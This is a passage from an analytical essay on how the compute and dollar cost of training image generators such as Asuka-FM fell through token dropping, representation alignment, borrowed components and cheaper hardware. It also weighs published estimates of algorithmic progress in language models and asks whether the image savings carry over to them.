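At 1,024 pixels, compressing the images with a ready-made autoencoder during training took 73% of the time in each step on an A40. Developers can compress them in advance, but the group estimates that storing 337,000 images at that resolution would take over 1.2 terabytes. High-resolution training on a home computer can therefore spend more time running the autoencoder than training the new network.

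### Skipping tokens

Normally every layer of the network processes every token. Neighbouring image patches have a lot in common, so developers have looked for ways to skip some of this work during training.

One way to reduce training costs is masking, which deletes some of the tokens and trains the network to fill the gaps from placeholders. The information in the deleted tokens is lost for that training step.

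In *TREAD* (Krause, Phan and colleagues, 2025), a random half of the tokens skip most of the middle layers and rejoin the rest near the end. This raised training speed from 1.86 to 3.03 steps a second. The model also learned more from each step. After 400,000 steps on ImageNet, a network with 675 million parameters had an FID of 7.38 (lower is better), compared with 19.47 for the same network without skipping.

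Krause and colleagues report a 37-fold speed-up over the standard model's best result, which took 7 million steps. Faster steps contribute a factor of about 1.6, and the remaining factor of about 23 comes from needing fewer steps to reach the same FID.

Routing some tokens around a network's middle layers may help because later layers then sometimes receive tokens directly from early layers, so the early layers have to learn more useful features. In a smaller network, routing half of the tokens this way improved FID from 43.47 to 21.34, but routing three quarters worsened it to 49.29.

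Park, Haji-Ali and colleagues (2025), in *SPRINT*, found a way to drop three quarters of the tokens without this damage:

1. The first two layers process every token.
2. The middle layers process only one token from each 2-by-2 group.
3. The program fills the empty positions with a placeholder and combines the result with the output of the first two layers, which still contains the fine detail.
4. The last two layers process the full set.

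A shorter stage of training on all the tokens follows, because the finished model will use all of them.

Park and colleagues claim that SPRINT cuts training FLOP 9.8-fold. When models with and without SPRINT were both trained for 1 million steps, the saving was 1.94-fold, and SPRINT improved FID from 10.9 to 9.15. At 400,000 steps, the saving was only 1.3-fold. As with TREAD, most of the claimed saving comes from needing fewer steps.

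The two groups got opposite results with TREAD. Krause and colleagues report that it improved the FID of one design, SiT-XL/2, from 17.20 to 4.89 after 400,000 steps. Park and colleagues tested it on an improved version of the same design and found that it worsened FID from 12.8 to 16.28. The share of tokens skipped may explain the difference, since Park and colleagues were interested in high drop rates, which Krause and colleagues had also found harmful. A developer who copies a published method with different settings may not get the published saving.

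### Why a 53% cut in FLOP didn't double the speed

*Asuka-FM* has 13 layers, and SPRINT thins out the tokens in nine of them. Each thinned layer takes about 23% of its usual FLOP, and recombining the tokens adds about 7% of a layer. The ratio of FLOP with SPRINT to FLOP without it is

(4 + 9 × 0.232 + 0.07) / 13 ≈ 0.474

The hardware overheads described earlier are one reason why the measured speed-up was 1.67 times instead of 2.11.

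Another reason is that the calculation leaves out up to 227 caption tokens and one token for the noise level, which the network also processes and SPRINT never drops. With all 228 included, the average layer handles 1,252 tokens in full training and 720 with SPRINT. The predicted speed-up is then 1.74 times, close to the measured figure.

However, the same count predicts a speed-up of only 1.38 times at 256 pixels, where the measured speed-up was 1.64 times. Many captions were probably shorter than the maximum, which would raise both predictions. The caption text therefore explains some of the shortfall at 512 pixels, but it is hard to tell how much.

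The saving over the whole run was even smaller, because the network processed every token for 62 of the 149 training hours. Processing the same images at full-token speed throughout would have taken about 205 hours and cost $67 instead of $49.

Token dropping may also reduce image quality somewhat. In a preliminary test on 87,000 anime faces, the SPRINT model reached an FID of 3.96 after its final full-token stage, while similar models trained on all tokens scored between 2.42 and 3.42. These models differed in batch size and training time, so the comparison is rough.

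At 1,024 pixels, SPRINT produced broken anatomy in scenes with several characters until the group trained on all the tokens again. The group thinks the first two layers cover too little of a large image to capture its content before the model starts dropping tokens. If so, developers of high-resolution models would have to drop fewer tokens or use more layers that process all of them, and either would reduce the saving.

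### Borrowing what another network has learned

A diffusion network has to learn to recognise objects as well as draw them. *Representation Alignment for Generation* (Yu, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) introduces REPA, a method that speeds up this learning by using DINOv2, a ready-made image-recognition network.

DINOv2 receives the clean image and produces a list of numbers for each patch. The diffusion network receives the noisy latent of the same image. Partway through the network, a small add-on converts its internal numbers into the same format as DINOv2's. The training program then measures how similar the two lists are for each patch and adjusts the diffusion network to reduce

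loss = prediction error − λ × average similarity

where λ sets how much the similarity counts. The diffusion network thus learns to work out from a noisy image what DINOv2 finds in the clean one.

With REPA, the largest model in the study reached an FID of 7.9 in 400,000 training steps. The same model without REPA needed 7 million steps to reach a similar FID, hence the claimed 17.5-fold speed-up. That figure counts only training steps, so it excludes the computation used to run DINOv2 on the images and the much larger amount used to train DINOv2.

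The benefit also depends on when in training you measure it. With the usual method for strengthening the influence of the prompt or label, REPA improved the final FID only from 2.06 to 1.80. *REPA Works Until It Doesn't* (2025) suggests that matching DINOv2 and removing noise require similar changes to the network early in training but later start to conflict, so continued matching can hold the network back.

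Savings from different methods also overlap. Krause and colleagues trained a 130-million-parameter model for 400,000 steps with each combination of REPA and TREAD:

| Method | FID |
|---|---|
| Neither | 43.47 |
| REPA | 34.63 |
| TREAD | 21.34 |
| Both | 20.06 |

REPA reduced FID by almost 9 points on its own but by only 1.3 points when the model already used TREAD. These results don't support multiplying the two headline speed-ups, which would give a factor of about 650.

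Rodrigo González and colleagues describe a training objective with no REPA term, so none of *Asuka-FM*'s saving comes from it.

### Which techniques combine

In *Speedrunning ImageNet Diffusion*, Bhanded (2025) added published techniques one at a time to a small model and measured the effect of each. The final version has 140 million parameters and took about 80 GPU-hours to train on H200 data-centre chips. Each row below gives the result after 400,000 training steps and includes the changes above it, except that REG replaces REPA.

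| Change | FID | Uses a new pretrained network? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 33.0 | – |
| REPA | 24.4 | Yes, DINOv2 |
| REG, an extension of REPA | 15.2 | Yes, DINOv2 |
| A different autoencoder | 10.56 | Yes |
| SPRINT | 4.58 | No |
| Three changes to normalisation and position encoding | 4.02 | No |
| Reusing attention values from the first layer | 3.64 | No |
| A contrastive training term and a different mix of noise levels | 3.56 | No |
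| Scoring an equal number of images from each category | 3.49 | No |

The changes that rely on pretrained networks cut FID by a factor of about three. The other changes cut it by another factor of three, mostly because of SPRINT. The new autoencoder didn't change the number of tokens, so it helped by producing latents that are easier to learn from.

The final change altered how Bhanded scored the model and didn't improve the model itself. The summary also pairs the final FID of 3.49 with an earlier version's KDD score of 0.319. The final model scored slightly worse on KDD, at 0.332. Bhanded prefers KDD because it agrees better with human judgement.

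The generator's images also became less varied. Recall, which measures how much of the variety in real images a generator covers, fell from 0.632 to 0.562 when Bhanded added SPRINT, and ended at 0.546. FID improved because individual images became more realistic.

The gains from some techniques didn't add together. Changing the activation function (the simple formula applied to numbers inside each layer) improved FID from 4.02 to 3.81, and reusing the first layer's attention values instead improved it to 3.64. Using both gave 3.81, worse than reusing the attention values alone, so Bhanded kept only that change.

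Other additions were redundant. *Beyond Point-Wise Matching* (2026) improved FID from 7.9 with REPA to 7.17 by making the network match the structure of a pretrained network's output. But when Bhanded tried another structural method on the version with an FID of 3.64, FID got slightly worse.

Early results were sometimes misleading too. Two alternatives to Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting a network's parameters, had lower errors at the start of training, but Adam had overtaken both by 400,000 steps. At that point one of them, Muon, had an FID of 48.70, compared with Adam's 4.09.

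All of these tests used ImageNet categories instead of written prompts, and Bhanded didn't try the combination on larger models. Separate evidence suggests that some of the parts work with text. Krause and colleagues used TREAD to cut the FID of a small text-to-image model from 35.68 to 20.55, and *Asuka-FM* uses SPRINT.

### Keeping the card busy

A training run can get cheaper without using fewer FLOP if the chip spends less time waiting. Rodrigo González and colleagues kept all the compressed 256-pixel images, about 52 gigabytes, in the computer's main memory so the chip didn't have to wait for the disk. They also cropped every image to a square of the same size, because images of different shapes would have made the software repeatedly recompile its instructions for the chip.

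The card reportedly averaged 75.6% of its rated speed during training, or 64.8% excluding repeated calculations. At 30%, the same useful work would have taken about 322 hours and cost $106, roughly twice the actual time and cost.

The 75.6% utilisation figure relies on the rule of thumb for FLOP per token, which may overstate both the utilisation and the run's total FLOP. In a separate test at 256 pixels, the group counted the network's operations with software and measured 51% of the rated speed.

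Small practical problems can waste much of this saving. When the group trained an anime version of the model, a slow network connection delayed the supply of compressed images and cut utilisation in that stage to 40%.

### Better captions and fewer images

Captions collected from the web often mention only part of what a picture shows. A network can learn more from each image if the caption also describes the colours, positions and background.

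Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, wrote five captions for each of *Asuka-FM*'s training images. The training program picked one of the five at random each time it used an image. The network processed the average image about 135 times and could have memorised its caption if there had been only one.

Using only 625,000 images also saved preparation time. The RTX 4090 compressed about 21 images a second at 512 pixels. At that speed, compressing 100 million images would take about 1,350 hours and cost $445, more than eight times *Asuka-FM*'s total cost.

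Better captions and carefully chosen images may be among the main reasons such a small run worked. But the group didn't train a version on ordinary web captions or randomly chosen images, so the size of this saving is unknown.

### What the bill leaves out

*Asuka-FM*'s $53.20 covers running the ready-made autoencoder and text encoder, but none of the costs in this table.

| Component | Where it came from | Cost left out |
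|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 autoencoder | Black Forest Labs | Training it |
| Text encoder with 230 million parameters | Liquid AI | Training it |
| Five captions per image | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, through the i1 dataset | Training the captioner and running it |
| Synthetic images | Collections made with FLUX, Midjourney and other models | Training the generators and running them |

The text encoder alone is larger than the 206-million-parameter network that the group trained. If Liquid AI trained it on 1 trillion tokens, a low figure for a current language model, the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives

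6 × 2.3 × 10⁸ × 10¹² ≈ 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

or about 21 times *Asuka-FM*'s total. The captioner uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Training it on 1 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, or 270 times *Asuka-FM*'s total.

It would be unfair to count all of this compute toward *Asuka-FM*'s total, because thousands of other projects can use the same components. The compute used to write the captions belongs more directly in that total. Five captions for each of 625,000 images makes about 3.1 million captions. If each took 1,000 tokens, image and text included, the captioner would have used about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or nearly 30% of the compute for the training run. A newcomer could skip this step by using the published captions, but would have to caption any new set of images.

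At least two of the five image collections are synthetic, and those two contain 250,000 images in total. So *Asuka-FM* was trained partly on the outputs of much more expensive generators, whose developers had already done some of the work of turning a messy collection of pictures into clear examples.

The $1,890 figure in *Stretching Each Dollar* similarly excludes the cost of compressing the images and running the captions through the text encoder. The compression cost is probably minor, since compressing 10 million images at 512 pixels would cost about $45 at the RTX 4090's speed and price.

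### New methods or work already paid for?

Token dropping is the only one of *Asuka-FM*'s savings in FLOP that is easy to separate from the rest. Without it, the run would have taken about 87 EFLOP instead of 66 for the same number of images. Token dropping therefore accounts for a factor of 1.3 in the 770-fold fall since Stable Diffusion, which leaves a factor of almost 600 for everything else.

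The immediate reason for the rest of the savings is that *Asuka-FM* is a small network trained on relatively few images. Anyone could have trained a network that way in 2022, but its images would probably have been much worse. Explaining the savings therefore also requires explaining why this approach worked well enough in 2026.

Some of the savings came from better network design. For example, the group removed a component that usually adjusts each layer to the noise level and gave the network a single extra token instead. In their preliminary tests, this cut the number of parameters by 28% without making the images worse. The rest of the savings came from the better captions, synthetic images, autoencoder and text encoder, all of which depend on other developers' spending.

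Stable Diffusion also used a pretrained text encoder, so only the improvement in borrowed components since 2022 can explain the fall. To measure it, researchers could train *Asuka-FM*'s network with the captions and components that were available in 2022. Rodrigo González and colleagues don't report such a test. The nearest evidence is Bhanded's series of changes, in which pretrained networks accounted for about half of the proportional improvement in FID. I would not be surprised by a larger share for *Asuka-FM*, 

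which also borrowed its captions and some of its images.

### Does it matter who paid?

The original cost of the autoencoder, text encoder and captions is arguably irrelevant. All three are free to download, so someone training a generator today pays about $53. Nobody can recall the copies already in circulation.

This is right for the access effect, which depends on what the next person has to pay. It is less convincing for the performance effect, because a leading developer that already has the best captioner and training data gains little from weaker versions that others have published.

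Suppose, for illustration, that the remaining factor of 600 is a factor of 20 from new methods times a factor of 30 from borrowed work. With token dropping included, the compute a newcomer needs falls 770-fold, or 4.8× a year. For a leader that can use only the methods, it falls 26-fold, or about 2.2× a year. A forecaster who applied the newcomer's rate to the leader would expect the next dangerous capability much too soon.

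Borrowing components also cuts costs in jumps. A developer who replaces web captions with good synthetic ones can't make the same saving again the next year. Borrowing keeps lowering costs only if someone keeps paying for better components and publishing them.

### Cheaper hardware

The price of computing fell as well. The table shows how many FLOP a dollar of rental would buy if each chip ran at its full rated speed. The A100 prices are those assumed in the previous section, and Rodrigo González and colleagues list the others.

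| Chip | Rated speed (trillion operations a second) | Price per hour | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 in 2022 | 312 | $4.00 | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| A100 in 2026 | 312 | $1.00 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| H100 | about 1,000 | $2.89 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| A40 | about 150 | $0.40 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| RTX 4090 | 165 | $0.33 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| H800 | about 1,000 | $1.50 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |

An A100 would have to rent for about $0.62 an hour to match the RTX 4090's rated speed per dollar. An H800 at $1.50 an hour offers a third more than either, so the consumer card isn't always the best value. The RTX 4090's main advantage for a hobbyist is that one card is cheap to rent and may already be in their home computer.

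At these prices, a dollar buys about 6.4 times as much rated speed on an RTX 4090 in 2026 as it did on an A100 in 2022. This is close to the long-run trend for AI chips, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.49× a year and which would give a factor of about 5.4 over the same 4.25 years.

The fall in dollar cost from $600,000 to $53.20 then divides up as follows:

| Source of the fall | Factor |
|---|---|
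| More rated speed per dollar | 6.4 |
| Higher utilisation | 2.3 |
| Token dropping | 1.3 |
| Smaller network, fewer images, better design and borrowed components | about 580 |

Hardware prices can also rise, for example when memory chips are scarce. If the RTX 4090's rental price rose by half, *Asuka-FM* would cost about $80 to train. That increase would cancel roughly a year of the usual improvement in price-performance, but it would barely affect a comparison with a run that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

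## Whether savings on image models carry over to language models

*Asuka-FM* used about 1/770 of the compute used to train Stable Diffusion v1, but forecasts about cyberattacks or automated research depend on language models. Some of the methods behind this reduction work only for images. Others have counterparts for text, but a method that saves compute on one graphics card may save much more or much less in a training run millions of times larger.

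### Which savings have a counterpart in text

An autoencoder saves compute by discarding visual detail that nobody notices. Text contains little that a developer could discard in the same way, because one wrong digit can break a program. The nearest equivalent is the tokenizer, which splits text into words and pieces of words before training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites a finding that an inefficient tokenizer adds 68% to the cost of training. Replacing it with an efficient one would therefore cut that cost by a factor of about 1.7, while an autoencoder can cut the FLOP in each layer of an image generator more than 400-fold.

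Skipping tokens works because neighbouring patches of an image have a lot in common. Neighbouring words usually have less in common, and a language model has to learn to predict every word, so skipping tokens would probably save less. Even for image generators, it contributed only a factor of 1.3 to the fall in training cost.

Savings from better training data carry over more easily. Developers of language models filter web pages and have larger models write new text, much as Rodrigo González and colleagues used captions from a larger model. REPA, which trains an image generator to match the internal representations of a pretrained network, also resembles distilling one language model into another.

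Keeping the chip busy speeds up training for any kind of model, but the gain is limited. The chip that trained *Asuka-FM* already averaged about three quarters of its rated speed, so even perfect software could make it only about a third faster. Byrnes (2026) makes the same argument about language models in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Such optimisations can save a lot when the first version of the software is poor, but they can't keep cutting costs tenfold every two years.

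### Rates for image recognition

The longest record of falling training compute comes from programs that label ImageNet photographs. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown re-implemented 15 popular open-source models and measured the compute needed to match AlexNet, a model from 2012. By 2019 that compute had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months.

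In *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to the results of about a hundred systems to separate the effect of better methods from the effects of more compute and data. They estimated that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. This is a 2.5× reduction per year, with an interval of 1.4× to 8×.

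The measured rate of savings depends heavily on the target accuracy. Epoch AI reports that Hernandez and Brown's approach can give rates that differ by about a factor of ten between easy and hard targets. An old model can reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, so newer methods seem to save little. It might never reach a hard target, however much compute it uses, so newer methods seem to account for nearly all the progress. The rate for image generators depends on the target quality in the same way.

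### Rates for language models

The best-known estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used data on hundreds of models released between 2012 and 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The study covered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

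Later estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started by putting 179 models on a single scale of capability. Few models have taken all the same tests, so they used 1,324 scores on 38 overlapping benchmarks and assumed that

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α controls how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They then related capability to training compute F:

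C = k ln F + b

The number k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

To find k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three families of Meta's Llama models, since Meta had trained each family with the same methods and data. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the annual fall was

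e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

This result is very sensitive to k. Llama 2 gave a k of 0.20 and a fall of 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 gave a k of 0.12 and a fall of 20×. A lower k means that extra compute improves a model less, so better algorithms and data must account for more of the improvement. With statistical uncertainty included, the estimates ranged from 1× (no improvement) to 50×.

Statistical models can also give wrong estimates when the leading companies have both the most compute and the best methods. The 2024 study assumed that everyone had equally good algorithms and data at any given time. Epoch AI's 2026 review, written by one of that study's researchers, cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

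The other main method is to choose a level of capability and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. A researcher finds the first model to reach that level, then later models that reached it with less compute. If a model took 10²⁴ FLOP to train in January 2024 and an equally capable one took 10²³ in January 2025, the requirement fell at a rate of 10× a year.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies this method to models from 2023 to 2025 at several levels of capability. "Catch-up" here means reaching a capability that some earlier model already had. A weighted average of the lines gave about 60× a year, but their median was 16×. The report's forecast for the following year was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

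Fitting a trend to only a few models can produce absurd results. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. If that saving recurred every month for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. The gap between the two models came from the companies' different methods and budgets rather than from a month of progress.

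Developers can also train models to do well on the benchmarks used to measure capability, which would make progress look faster under either method. Another problem is that companies rarely publish how much compute they use for post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
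| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| The 2024 study | Language, pre-training | 2.8× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues | Language, mostly pre-training | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Language, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× |
| Epoch AI's review | Language, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |

The last row is a best guess with an 80% interval, and according to the review it could change from day to day. A rate of 10× a year also seems too fast to come from new algorithms alone. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate its training would be nearly a million times as efficient. Yet both are transformers, and the design changes between them are fairly modest. The review offers two explanations: some algorithms save more as training runs grow, and much of the improvement came from data.

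### Savings that grow with the training run

Before transformers, many language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time and carry forward a running memory. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same web text. They measured each model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, and fitted the best results to

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

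C is the training compute, A is a constant for each kind of network, and 1.9 is an estimate of the error that no model could remove. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers.

To match a transformer trained with C FLOP, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's saving therefore grows as C^0.39, or by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in compute.

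In the 2025 version of the study, the saving was 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶. In a revised version, it was 7.9× at about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and the fitted exponents imply nearly 30× at 3 × 10¹⁶. Someone who tested transformers only at the smaller amount of compute would have badly underestimated the saving at the larger one.

Most other improvements were small and helped about equally at every size. On a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, a newer activation function cut training compute by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word positions cut it by 1.44. Four such changes would have cut it by a factor of 3.43 if their effects multiplied, but together they cut it by only 1.33. Removing one modern component at a time can exaggerate its value because the other components were designed to work with it. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern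 car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T.

The other saving that grew with scale came from a change in how developers divide compute between a larger network and more text. Under an earlier rule, Kaplan scaling, ten times the compute meant a network about 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much text. The Chinchilla rule of 2022 increases the two by more similar amounts. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching rules cuts the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2 for a language model trained with *Asuka-FM*'s compute, so a researcher with one consumer card could easily have dismissed the change as minor. The factor rises to 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 46 at 10²⁵.

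### How far the measurements stretch

Gundlach and colleagues could explain a total saving of only about 76× at 10¹⁵ FLOP, even after adding published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The 2024 study had estimated the total saving at 22,000× between 2012 and 2023.

They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a leading training run in 2023, and got a total of 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. (The 2025 version had 6,930×.) Measured in orders of magnitude, the two savings that grow with scale made up 88% of the 3,360×. This total is within a factor of 6.5 of the 2024 study's total. However, the 2024 study's halving time of eight months would give about 93,000× over 11 full years, so the remaining gap depends on which of that study's figures you use.

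According to Epoch AI, the LSTM experiments stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so reaching the 2023 figure means extrapolating to more than 100,000 times the compute of any LSTM run the group measured. To see how much this mattered, the group changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction. The total saving ranged from 485× to 35,860× with the result at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, and from 17× to 2.16 million× without that constraint. I trust the direction of the effect much more than the total.

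If the direction of these estimates is right, small developers have gained far less from new algorithms than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, better algorithms may have brought a saving of only 20× over a decade, less than the 32× they attribute to better hardware.

How much the savings depend on the size of training runs matters for limits on training compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), using the study's earlier figures, compares a 21,400× saving from 2017 to 2025 with a 155× saving if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The smaller saving is about 1.9× a year, and nearly all of it came from the switch to transformers. At that rate, it would take about 12 years before a capability that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today could be trained on one consumer graphics card, compared with seven years at 3× a year. A ban on large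 runs would then remain effective for longer than many people expect.

### Why a saving on one card might not last

Some savings may shrink as training runs grow. Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering out poor text helps when compute is scarce but makes models worse when compute is plentiful. Other savings exist mainly at large scale. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, while Llama 3.1-405B took about 30.8 million hours on more powerful H100s. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that the most effective of DeepSeek's innovations work best at scale.

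Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed to train *Asuka-FM* by a factor of three. Training Grok 4 took more than seven million times as much compute as training *Asuka-FM*, or nearly seven tenfold increases. The table shows what happens to the saving if it changes slightly with each tenfold increase.

| Change in the saving per tenfold increase in compute | Saving at *Asuka-FM*'s size | Saving at Grok 4's size |
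|---|---|---|
| Grows by 20% | 3× | 10.5× |
| Stays the same | 3× | 3× |
| Shrinks by 20% | 3× | 0.65× |

In the last row, the method would make the large run about 50% more expensive. A researcher who tested two sizes, one ten times the other, could easily miss a 20% change, because differences between repeated runs might hide it. A developer therefore needs to test a method at several widely spaced sizes before relying on it in an expensive run.

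### How much of the progress came from data

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that better data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. Developers used to train on barely sorted web pages. They now filter their text heavily, pay experts to write more of it, and generate much of the rest with other models. As Byrnes notes, companies wouldn't spend billions of dollars a year on expert data if it made little difference.

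DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of a larger language model's performance with 3% of the compute used to train that model. The 3% doesn't include the compute for training the larger model, which a leading developer would still have to pay for.

The most direct test comes from Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose a published training recipe and a public text dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models using different combinations of recipe and dataset. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a seventh of *Asuka-FM*'s total. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

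Better text made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Patel and Han consider the two mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in test scores. But the measured improvement from the 2019 recipe and text to the 2025 pair was 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, compared with the 44× expected if the savings multiplied. Savings on image generators also overlapped when Krause and colleagues combined REPA with token skipping.

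Careful data selection might matter less for the largest models. A small model has limited capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, but a large one can probably learn from good text even when it is mixed with a lot of poor text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so developers have to repeat it. Patel and Han say that dozens of repetitions give worse results than a larger, less selective collection. Repeating a diverse set of images did little harm to Zeng and colleagues' image generator, but developers of large language models can't assume the same is true of text.

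Another objection is that Gundlach and colleagues' 2025 version came within a factor of about three of the 2024 study's total without any contribution from data. The online comment *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data* points out that a naive reader would conclude that better data had saved at most a factor of three in 11 years, but suggests that this conclusion is too strong. The experiments measured how well models predicted a fixed kind of web text, and better data seems more likely to improve performance on practical tasks.

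Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress, which Epoch AI raises as a further difficulty. Its reviewer thinks that data and scale both played important roles, but isn't sure that either explanation makes complete sense. That seems a fair reading. Capabilities kept improving over the year before the review even though training compute grew little, and better data explains this more easily than savings that depend on ever larger runs.

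Neither explanation covers everything that has changed since 2024. Patel and Han note that many recent gains came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. Forethought thinks this probably works better at scale, since a model that never succeeds gives training nothing to reward. The evidence is only suggestive, and *Asuka-FM* can't help settle the question because its training has no comparable stage.

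### The cost of repeating GPT-2

The closest parallel to *Asuka-FM* among language models is nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. According to figures from Karpathy that Byrnes quotes, OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 TPU chips for a week, for about $43,000. Training nanochat took three hours on eight H100s and cost $73.

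If the H100s ran at 40% of their rated speed, the nanochat run used about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly half of *Asuka-FM*'s total. Each of these small runs matches an older and much more expensive model on some measures of quality.

The cost of matching GPT-2 fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5× a year. The equivalent dollar rate for image generators was 6.5× to 9.0×, so the cost of this small language model fell much more slowly. Byrnes suggests how the 600-fold fall might divide up:

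| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software optimisations | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

These are guesses chosen to fit the total, and Byrnes says he has no experience training language models. If they are about right, algorithms and data together cut the compute needed 40-fold, or about 1.7× a year. That is close to the 1.57× a year that Patel and Han measured at similar sizes, but well below the 4.8× estimated for image generators, and below even the cautious estimate of 2.8×.

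The comparison is inexact because the language figures start in 2019 and the image figures in 2022, and because small image generators may have benefited more from borrowed components. Progress could also have been faster at a higher level of capability. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from 2025 that took about as much training compute and scores much higher on a broad test of knowledge. From results for models in the GPT series, Epoch calculates a fall of 2× to 5× a year.

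### What agreement between the rates would show

Even if better measurements showed that training costs for image generators and language models were both falling by a factor of about 3 each year, that would not by itself show that the same progress was driving both, or that a forecaster could use the cheaper image experiments to track language models.

This could be wrong, because similar estimates may have different causes. Byrnes discusses three published estimates, which imply that language model costs halve about every six, seven and a half, and eight months. The first is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which Byrnes thinks may count some hardware gains twice. The second is about the cost of running models, which Byrnes attributes mainly to distillation. The third, from the 2024 study, may mostly reflect the growing advantage of transformers over LSTMs.

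The measured rate of efficiency progress depends on which older model is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, because the saving increases with scale, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers, because that saving stays at a factor of two. The rate for image generators also depends on the comparison model.

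The ranges are also so wide that they could easily overlap even if the true rates differed. The interval is 1.4× to 8× a year for image recognition and 1.5× to 64× for language pre-training. Both are consistent with a shared rate of 3×, but also with a rate of 2× for one and 7× for the other.

Agreement between image and language models would be stronger evidence if it held for individual methods. If a change to a transformer saved the same proportion of compute on images and text at several model sizes, that would be a reason to expect the same of the next such change. For now, the rate for image generators is a poor substitute for a direct estimate from language models.

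### Testing whether a saving transfers

A researcher could test whether savings carry over by choosing a method that applies to both kinds of model, such as a new way of adjusting the network's parameters. They would train an image generator and a language model with and without the method at five sizes, from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOP, doing each run three times. At the price per FLOP of the *Asuka-FM* run, the 60 runs would cost about $11,000. Each version would also need its own tuning, because a poorly tuned baseline makes any new method look good. The tuning could cost several times as much as the 60 runs.

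To test whether the image results improve a prediction about language, the researcher would predict the saving at 10²¹ FLOP using only the language runs up to 10²⁰, then repeat the prediction with the image results included. Adding a sixth size, 10²² FLOP, would make the test more demanding but raise the cost of the runs to about $110,000, and even the runs at that size would use 50,000 times less compute than Grok 4's.

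One method could succeed by luck, so the test would have to cover about a dozen, including some that change the training data. If the image results made the predictions clearly more accurate, cheap image experiments would give forecasters early information about language models. If they didn't, the money would be better spent on more language-model runs.

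## How image-generating capability has spread in practice

People were adapting and sharing image generators before small groups were training them cheaply from scratch. The cost of training a basic generator has fallen from hundreds of thousands of dollars to about $50, but the ones that small groups trained for under $2,000 date from 2025 and 2026. By then, people had been adapting and sharing image models for more than two years, starting from models that someone else had trained. This timing suggests that cheap training from scratch isn't what spread the capability, even though image generators should be the clearest case of it doing so.

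### From a company's cluster to a phone

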